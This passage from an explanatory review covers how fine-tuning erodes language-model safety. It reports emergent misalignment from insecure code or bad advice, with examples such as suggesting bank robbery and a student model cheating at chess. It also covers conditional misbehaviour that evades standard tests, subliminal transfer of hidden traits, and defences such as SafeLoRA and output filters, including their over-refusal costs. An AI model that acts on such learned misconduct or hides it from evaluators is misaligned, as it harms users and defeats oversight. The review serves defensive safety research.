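Betley and colleagues trained other models on two altered versions of the data. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither version produced broad misconduct on the standard questions. Since the second version kept the original answers, insecure code alone was evidently not enough to cause the misconduct. They suggested that giving users insecure code without telling them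 requires a malicious motive, while supplying it on request does not.

The teaching version's stated purpose limited where misconduct appeared in GPT-4.1 but did not prevent it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on this version and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they reworded the questions as requests for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching data reached only 0.3%.

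### How this differs from losing refusals

The model's refusal to give a napalm recipe was an early sign that it hadn't simply become more compliant. Betley and colleagues also compared the models trained on code with models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The models trained on code gave malicious answers much more often to innocuous questions, such as what they would wish for.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before further training, 7% of its answers already counted as misaligned, but only in a few narrow areas. Training on bad advice made both this model and the ordinary GPT-4o broadly misaligned, to about the same degree, so lost refusals can't explain the change in this model.

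The two problems therefore need different tests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested models with emergent misalignment on a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong signal. Someone who customises a model and checks only whether it still refuses such requests could miss the misalignment. Conversely, the audio models that Roh and colleagues tuned on harmless recordings stopped refusing, but that doesn't mean they would volunteer harmful advice.

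### Bad advice and very small adapters

Insecure code turned out to be a fairly weak trigger. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. Training on wrong answers in any field produced more misconduct than insecure code did, and training on correct answers produced none. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot when skimming the data.

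Models can also become misaligned without being trained to copy bad answers. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so they took this as a sign that specifying broad misconduct takes little information, perhaps because the model already represents it.

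In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a model broadly misaligned, training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Models with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent. Models trained on insecure code were less coherent, often producing garbled text or answering ordinary questions with code. Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using financial advice and adapters of rank 1 and rank 32.

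A rank-1 adapter can only push a matrix's output along a single direction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has 8,192 weights, which can store roughly two kilobytes at about two bits each. That is too little to hold the bad ideas about money, medicine and politics behind the misconduct, so the model must have had them from pretraining, along with some internal direction that makes it more likely to use them.

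Soligo and colleagues found such a direction by subtracting a model's average internal state during aligned answers from its average state during misaligned ones. Adding this difference to an aligned model made it misbehave, and removing it from several misaligned models, tuned on different data, made them behave better. As with the single direction for refusal, later layers can turn one change into many different effects, and a direction that is enough to cause misconduct may not be the only one involved. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misconduct, and signs that different rank-1 adapters within one model specialised in different kinds.

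### Features for a type of character

Wang and colleagues interpreted this direction more specifically. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They trained it on GPT-4o's internal states as the model processed pretraining text, because they suspected that the relevant concepts formed during pretraining.

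1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 open-ended questions before and after training on bad data, and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen.
2. They took the top 1,000 and added each one to the original model's states, to see which caused misconduct.
3. They subtracted the strongest of these from the misaligned models, to see whether the misconduct went away.
4. They read the pretraining passages that activated each feature most.

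The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the tuned models misbehave less. In the main set of experiments, how much the feature's activity increased perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

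On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. When the fine-tuning data consist of bad advice, making the villain more active raises the probability of every answer in the data, so training strengthens it. The model then answers other questions in that character too. This fits the teaching control, since a helpful teacher's assistant would also write vulnerable code on request. Some of the misaligned o3-mini models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

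In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that training on bad advice also reduced the activity of features associated with giving explanations and sensible advice. The feature whose activity fell most was normally strongest at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring its activity brought misconduct below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Such features seem to protect against misconduct, but suppressing them in the original model did little to make it misbehave.

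The finding extends beyond OpenAI's models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

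This is strong evidence that the features contribute to the misconduct, because changing them changed behaviour in both directions. The evidence that a single persona is responsible is weaker. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while adding a sarcasm feature did reduce its accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found that no single feature reproduced any tuned model's pattern of misconduct. "Persona" is therefore a label for a mixture of features that people readily interpret as a character.

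### Is the general lesson easier to learn?

Persona features explain how a model could generalise so widely, but not why it doesn't learn a narrower rule instead. If every training example is risky financial advice, "give reckless advice" and "give reckless advice about money" fit the data equally well. But the narrow rule is more complicated, because the model must also learn when to apply it. A rank-1 adapter could learn the general rule by responding to something present in every prompt, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. To learn the narrow rule, it would have to respond to the topic of money and little else.

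*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research finding that models tuned on different sets of bad data converge on a shared representation of general misalignment. This broad solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than a narrow one.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find the narrow solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules, but found no meaningful case where one run learned the data at least as well as another and gave better-aligned answers elsewhere. In most of their experiments, misconduct rose steadily as the training loss fell. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, since all the schedules may have led to similar solutions.

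An experiment in *Conditional misalignment* gives stronger evidence, although it had a different purpose. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe, so a general rule of harming the user would fit the data badly. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were when the user asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. The model had learned from the safe recipes to limit its misconduct to contexts involving fish or the sea, but in those contexts the misconduct still spread to subjects unrelated to cooking. One would expect this if models generalise as widely as their training data allow.

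Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model forget the developer's training and return to the habits of the base model. Zhang and colleagues compared base and misaligned models question by question and found a correlation of only about 0.3 between their scores, with clearly different averages in most cases. Forgetting may therefore contribute, but it can't be the main cause. They also found that the model's internal state on reading a question, measured before any bad training, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers would later be. Broad misconduct varies considerably from question to question, partly because of how the original model represents each one.

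### How quickly do good examples reverse it?

Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misconduct declined, though some kinds hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. Because so few examples largely reversed the change, the insecure code probably altered which of its existing behaviours the model uses, rather than destroying any of them.

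Rao and colleagues saw a similar reversal in Qwen after 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model then seemed to resist further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could be misaligned again. At least part of the apparent change of character was therefore a response to the length of the answers. They tested only one 14-billion-weight model, so this doesn't overturn the result for GPT-4o, but it is a good reason to match answer lengths in any such comparison.

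Reversal can also be incomplete in ways the standard questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues further trained their insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conversation, after which it answered the standard questions almost without fault. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resemble the original training data, a small share of its answers, 0.41%, were still misaligned. The gap between the two conditions was far larger when they mixed the good and bad examples together in training.

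| Share of insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the code format, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix up to 90% insecure code. A model trained on some bad examples among many good ones could therefore pass the usual test but misbehave whenever a request resembles the bad examples. Conditional misbehaviour of this kind also limits inoculation prompting, which tries to prevent the effect by giving the model an innocent or explicit reason for the bad answers during training.

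### How robust is the finding?

Most studies have measured misalignment the way the original study did. The model answers a few questions, usually the same eight, many times each, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers repeatedly, changing only the judge and the treatment of borderline scores. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

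They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless data. After training on unpopular tastes in art and music, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological answers, 4.5% did. Rates of a few per cent, which are common in this literature, may therefore reflect little more than training on something unusual. The 40% that Turner and colleagues found is much harder to explain this way.

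When Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written text, some versions scored as both misaligned and incoherent. After they excluded versions with too many incoherent answers, misalignment fell below 1% for every dataset of this kind.

The most careful replication so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets with rank-32 LoRA, and replaced the few standard questions with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For each kind they calculated

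Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. A rise from 10% to 37%, for example, gives 0.27/0.9 = 0.3. The table shows averages over all the datasets, with coherence and capability in percentage points.

| Model | Shift towards misconduct | Change in coherence | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
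| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on good answers to the same prompts, and the conduct of these control models barely changed. This indicates that the bad answers cause the effect in most of these models. Capability loss may account for part of Ministral's high score. Refusal rates changed by at most about six points on average, which is further evidence that this problem is separate from lost refusals. Model size made no clear difference, although the early comparison of GPT-4o with its smaller relatives had suggested that it would.

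The two newest models were the least affected, but there is only thin evidence that developers have fixed the problem. Most of Gemma 4's shift was in deception, at 0.425, although deception was already common in every model before tuning. Qwen3.8 mixes most of its information between tokens through a mechanism other than ordinary attention. The adapters didn't touch that mechanism, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may therefore have less influence on the model. That is possible, though the adapters did cover every MLP block, and in other models one rank-1 adapter had been enough to produce the effect. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

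In this replication, the original method of training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the standard eight questions, averaged over the eight models. It did produce a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, which those questions did not detect. Across all 104 tuned models, the standard questions were a good indicator of the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84) but a poor indicator of what kind of change it was.

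### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The training data in all these experiments were visibly wrong or odd in some way, but in 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case where the data looked ordinary. They told a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model, the student, on the numbers alone, and the student began naming the owl as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning. Later researchers have passed on emergent malicious conduct in the same way.

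The method has an important limit. The preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training has changed the teacher's by a small amount δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

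ηJᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even numbers, therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights and whatever else they encode. A student with a different starting point has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

How strongly a trait passes from a teacher model to its student varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers that loved owls named the owl as their favourite in 9% of answers, while students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65%. When the teachers hated owls or crimson, the figures were 0% and 3%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found large differences between traits, and describes earlier work showing that the effect is brittle.

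Researchers have nevertheless extended it well beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. A student trained on 11,000 of that model's answers to unrelated instructions reached 59.8%. In another test, the teacher cheated in every game of chess against a program it couldn't beat fairly. A student that saw only the teacher's number sequences cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untuned model. A student learned a harder task, predicting the output of a small random network, only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens instead of the teacher's finished text.

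This matters for customisation because models now write much of the training data, and filtering that data for bad content wouldn't remove a trait that leaves no visible sign in it. It also raises a doubt about emergent misalignment, since a model wrote most of the bad-advice datasets and might have passed on a hidden trait through them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Training on the most downvoted answers produced broad misconduct, so a hidden signal from another model isn't necessary. The most upvoted answers also led to some misconduct, though less.

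## How can safety be kept when a model is customised, and who is responsible for it?

A customiser can keep a model refusing harmful requests by changing the training data, by restricting how training changes the weights, or by testing and repairing the finished model. Most of these methods either reduce performance on the task or make the model refuse more harmless requests. Their success also varies between models, so a method that works well on Llama may not work as well on Qwen or Gemma.

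### Adding safety examples to the data

The simplest remedy is to mix some refusals into the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 20,000 Alpaca examples and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers. The requests came from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, mostly refusals. The researchers then tuned LLaMA and Falcon base models on each mixture with LoRA.

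Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or about 2% to 5% of the data, made its answers much less harmful and left its general ability almost unchanged. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, for example, the model scored 77.2 with no safety examples and 77.1 with 500. But the model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

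The wording of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained on examples that phrased harmful requests as questions ("How do I...?") still complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. Safety examples should therefore resemble the requests that users will make.

Bianchi and colleagues started from base models, so their finding that a few hundred examples can teach refusal doesn't show that the same number will preserve it in an aligned chat model. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried adding safety examples when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on about 50,000 Alpaca examples, the model failed to refuse 87% of harmful requests, and adding safety examples reduced this only to 80%. However, they seem to have added only about ten, whereas 3% would have been 1,500. When they added the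 same number to a dataset of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, the failure rate fell from 45% to 10%, and the summaries were about as good as before. The share of safety examples probably matters more than their number.

Researchers now treat a random 3% mix as a baseline to beat. *SPARD* (2026), for instance, selects safety examples for their relevance and diversity. Screening out bad training examples is also a useful precaution, but it can't catch every misuse. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that data that look harmless can still introduce harmful behaviour.

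### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

Sometimes the same answers in the training data contain both something useful and something unwanted. Inoculation prompting, introduced in 2025, is a way to deal with this. The customiser adds to each training prompt an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

Suppose a firm wants to train a model to copy the format of some old customer emails, but the emails are rude. The firm adds "You are a rude assistant" to every training prompt. Without that instruction, the model might give a rude word a probability of 0.1, so the upward push on the word's score would be 0.9. With it, the probability might already be 0.7, which cuts the push to 0.3. Training then pushes the model less towards rudeness in general, and whatever rudeness the model does learn is tied to the instruction. The instruction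 doesn't make the format more likely, so the model still has to learn it.

By the same reasoning, an instruction that is too broad could also explain the behaviour the firm wants, and the model would then learn less of it. The customiser has to know what the unwanted trait is, so the method is a poor defence against side effects that nobody has noticed. The method may also leave the trait in place for prompts that resemble the training prompts, as Dubiński and colleagues' work on conditional misalignment suggests.

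### Projecting the adapter onto the safety training

SafeLoRA, the method that Hsu and colleagues proposed, leaves the data and training alone and edits the finished adapter. It needs the weights of both the aligned chat model and its base model. For each matrix that has an adapter, a program computes

- V = W_aligned − W_base
- C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

V is everything that the developer's post-training changed in that matrix. Multiplying the LoRA update ΔW by C keeps only the part that lies in the output directions V uses. The program makes this replacement only if the update and its projection point in sufficiently different directions:

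ΔW ← CΔW if cosine(ΔW, CΔW) < τ

For example, suppose V affects only the first of a layer's two outputs, and the adapter shifts the outputs by (3, 4). The projection is (3, 0), and the cosine between the shift and its projection is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. If the threshold τ is 0.7, the program replaces the update with its projection, so the adapter no longer changes the second output. If τ is 0.5, the program keeps the original update.

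Hsu and colleagues mostly used a shortcut, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall magnitude of V. It was about 250 times faster to compute and worked at least as well in their comparison. It keeps more of the update in directions where V is strong and less where V is weak, so it isn't strictly a projection.

In the SafeLoRA paper's tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 87% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca, and SafeLoRA cut this to 7%. When the training data was dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, SafeLoRA cut the rate from 45% to 9%, while the score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 50.7 to 49.8. With training on the summaries alone, the method raised that score for Llama 2 (49.6 to 51.0) but lowered it for Llama 3 (49.0 to 47.6).

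The weak point is the assumption that V represents safety. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and solve problems, so V mixes safety with these other changes. Projecting onto V could keep a harmful change and remove a useful one.

#### The National Research Council's comparison

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with plain LoRA in their study of safety measurement. The table gives the most accurate version each method produced for each model and task. All figures are percentages, and Llama Guard 3 judged the harmfulness of answers.

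| Task and model | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 67.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 4B | 72.8 | 79.1 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 8B | 76.8 | 81.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Science10k, Llama 3.2 1B | 55.4 | 47.4 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Science10k, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.1 | 69.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
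| Science10k, Qwen3 4B | 75.3 | 76.8 | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| Science10k, Qwen3 8B | 77.7 | 75.9 | 5.7 | 9.7 |

On maths, SafeLoRA made all four models safer, and the two Qwen models also became more accurate. On science questions, it made both 8-billion-weight models less accurate and more harmful. Every Llama model lost some accuracy, and the smallest lost eight points on science.

Choosing the safest version of a customised model instead of the most accurate could leave little improvement from the training. For Llama 3.1 8B on maths, the safest SafeLoRA version gave harmful answers only 2.5% of the time, but its accuracy was 49.7%, barely above the model's 45.9% before any tuning.

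### Keeping the update out of safety directions

*SaLoRA* (2025) builds the restriction into training. Before training starts, a program runs the chat model on harmful requests with safe answers and finds the 32 strongest directions in each layer's output. If these directions are the columns of U, the program computes a fixed matrix

C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The adapter then contributes CBAx instead of BAx. Whatever A and B learn, the adapter can't directly move a layer's output along those 32 directions. The protection is still incomplete, because each layer also receives inputs that adapters in earlier layers have changed.

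After training on Alpaca at rank 16, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 23.7% of the time with plain LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. For a Mistral model, the rate went from 47.8% before training to 82.5% with plain LoRA and 31.7% with SaLoRA. The test requests came from the same collection as the ones used to find the safety directions, so these results may overstate how well SaLoRA works.

SaLoRA also scored higher than plain LoRA on common-sense questions, with 62.9% against 59.2% at rank 16. The gain seems to come from the starting values of A and B, which SaLoRA chooses to suit the task. Without them it did worse than plain LoRA, which suggests that the restriction itself makes the task harder to learn.

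In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SaLoRA on two newer models, using 5,000 Alpaca examples and 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests refused.

| Model | Original | LoRA, harmless data | SaLoRA, harmless data | LoRA, 5% harmful | SaLoRA, 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 95% | 99% | 4% | 16% |
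| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 6% | 12% |

With harmless data, plain LoRA didn't weaken refusals and even increased them in Llama, so SaLoRA had no damage to prevent, though Li and colleagues take these results as support for it. When 5% of the data were harmful, there was a lot of damage, and SaLoRA prevented very little of it. Li and colleagues didn't report how well the models learned the task.

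#### When some of the data are harmful

A customiser may not know that a dataset contains harmful examples, so it matters how well these methods work on such data. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on 19,000 examples of precise instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. They used IFEval to measure how well the models followed precise instructions, and counted an answer to a harmful request as unsafe if it contained no common refusal phrase.

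| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, skill | Llama, not refused | Gemma 3 4B, skill | Gemma, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 73.6 | 2.7% | 76.5 | 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0 | 60.6% | 84.4 | 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9 | 62.1% | 85.1 | 4.0% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6 | 40.6% | 85.0 | 54.6% |
| RESTA | 66.5 | 5.2% | 63.6 | 6.5% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7% | 85.8 | 1.4% |

SafeLoRA nearly solved the problem in Gemma but did not reduce it in Llama. This may be because Marchenko Breneur and colleagues left its threshold at the default of 0.5 for both models. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 when using SafeLoRA for comparison. A customiser would have to tune it too, testing safety and task performance at each value.

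CSULoRA did best overall. Like SafeLoRA, it uses the difference between the aligned and base weights, but it considers both the inputs and the outputs of each matrix. It splits the adapter's update into four parts according to whether the input side and the output side lie within the main directions of that difference. It leaves the part where both do unchanged and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), where λ is larger the more that part dominates the update. A part with λ = 3 shrinks to a quarter of its strength. This gradual shrinking avoids a threshold, but it removed about four points of the skill Llama had gained. The results come from a single seed and from the method's own designers, so other researchers need to repeat them.

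### Switching safety on only when needed

*CLEAR* (2026) takes a different approach, with a separate LoRA adapter for safety and a small network, called a gate, that decides how strongly to apply it. Before the model answers, the gate reads the internal states that the request produces in three layers and outputs a number g between 0 and 1. Each adapted matrix then computes

h′ = (W + gΔW)h

A question about burst pipes might get a g of 0.02, which leaves the model almost unchanged, while a request for help with fraud might get 0.95. The gate is trained on about 260,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless ones that look dangerous and harmful ones worded to seem harmless. The adapter is trained only on unsafe requests paired with safe answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, in percentages.

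| Version | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Safe requests refused (XSTest) | Maths (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 32.3 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| Full fine-tuning on safety data | 2.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| Safety LoRA, always on | 0.0 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| CLEAR | 0.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |

The gate preserved most of the maths ability that an ordinary safety adapter destroyed, and it roughly halved the increase in needless refusals. On general knowledge, CLEAR scored slightly below the version with the adapter always on. The gate also worked less well on the small Gemma 2 2B, which lost about five points on maths and refused 9.6% of safe requests, up from 4.8%.

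A harmful request that gets a low score bypasses the safety adapter. The model also has to process each prompt once for the gate before answering. Because the adapter's strength changes with every request, developers cannot merge it permanently into the weights.

More importantly for customisers, the experiments added safety to existing chat models and didn't test models customised for another task. In principle, a firm could attach the safety adapter alongside its own. Cao and colleagues' finding that signs of harm remain readable after benign tuning gives some reason to expect the gate to keep working. But the firm's adapter would change the states the gate reads, so the combination would need its own tests.

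### Retesting and repairing the finished model

Whichever remedy a customiser uses, they should test the model as it will run, with its adapter, chat template, standing instructions and filters in place. The tests should include both dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and should be repeated after any change to the data, the seed or the starting model.

If a model's refusals have weakened, the customiser can train it on safety data again. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives an idea of the effects, though the company trained NVIDIA's open models as released, not models with weakened refusals. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, one of these models, had a risk score of 25.8 on a test of 500 dangerous prompts when it reasoned before answering. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 20.8 without adding refusals. Further training, including preference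 training, lowered it to 15.3, but the model then refused 12.5% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, up from 8.0%. Its accuracy on a graduate-level science test didn't fall. These are the company's own results for a service it sells.

Other repairs need no further training. RESTA adds a "safety vector", a fixed set of weight changes, back into the tuned model. In a test by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, it restored most refusals but left both models worse at following instructions than before tuning. *SafeMERGE* blends a safe model's weights into selected layers, which should affect task performance less than changing every layer.

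*HyperSafe* (2026) restores safety while the model is running, using an added network with 3% to 4% as many weights as the model. LoRA tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, depending on the test. HyperSafe brought it below 1% for all 12 datasets it had not been trained on, and task accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. If other researchers can reproduce this, it would be a much better trade-off than most alternatives.

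#### Filters outside the model

A customiser can also use a separate model to filter inputs and outputs, without changing the tuned model. This doesn't affect performance on the target task unless the filter blocks a legitimate request. In *HyperSafe*'s tests, Llama Guard 4, a filter with 12 billion weights, missed 6.5% of the harmful prompts in one collection and 6.7% in another. If a tuned model complies with 20% of harmful requests and the filter misses 6.5% of harmful requests, about 1.3% get through (0.20 × 0.065), provided the two fail independently. The true figure may well be higher, because a well-disguised request can get past both.

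A filter that checks only requests would not catch emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. The filter has to check the answers as well. Filters also protect only the service they are part of, so if a firm publishes its customised weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

### When does a customiser become the provider?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, among other things. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and aren't legally binding.

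A rough calculation shows that ordinary customisation falls far below that line. Full training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, and LoRA takes a little over four. Inkling, for example, has 41 billion active weights and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. A customiser who trains it three times over on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses only 1.5 million tokens.

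| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling's pretraining | 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| One third of that | | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| The LoRA run | 4 × 41 billion × 1.5 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The LoRA run is about 15 million times too small to count. Even full fine-tuning with two passes over two million examples of 1,000 tokens each would be nearly 4,000 times too small. If a customiser can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For most models, this is one third of 10²³ operations, more than 100,000 times the computation used in the LoRA run.

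Almost nobody who tunes a model with an adapter will therefore become a provider under this test. The few who do have duties only for their modification, such as documenting the new training data. The rule is easy to apply, but the amount of computation used is a poor measure of how tuning affects safety. Cao and colleagues' experiments showed that a short LoRA run on harmless data can greatly weaken a chat model's refusals. The original developer cannot control such a run on open weights, and the person who does it has no duties as a model provider.

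The customiser can still be responsible under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, the finished applications built on models. These rules depend on what the system is for. A system that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals' life or health insurance, for example, counts as high-risk. An insurer that builds one can have extensive duties as its provider, whether it used a LoRA adapter, full fine-tuning or only a prompt.

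### Guidance for firms that use open weights

On a closed fine-tuning service, the supplier can screen training data, test the tuned model and filter its answers. A firm that runs open weights on its own machines has to arrange these safeguards itself, and more firms will have to do so once OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027. However, these firms can use safety methods such as SafeLoRA and CSULoRA, which need both the base and the aligned weights. Customers of a closed service do not have access to those weights.

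In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, guidance for firms in this position. According to Scale AI, it classifies the risks of deploying an open-weight model and supplies evaluations to measure them. The guidance is voluntary, but it gives firms a list of risks to test for before and after customising a model.

The list goes beyond dangerous requests. Scale AI worked on four of its risk areas: deliberate misuse, unfair profiling of people, excessive length caused by planted instructions, and users' overreliance on the model. To test for profiling, the company wrote 260 requests to score or sort people by traits such as religion or national origin, and paired each with a lawful version of the same task. Before training, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt declined only 8% of the profiling requests. After reinforcement learning that took 27 GPU-hours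 and about $186 of computing, it declined 59% and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions. It also declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas that its training had not covered, tenant screening and enforcement. An insurer could easily afford this training, but it would need other controls as well, because the model would still comply with about two in five requests to profile customers.
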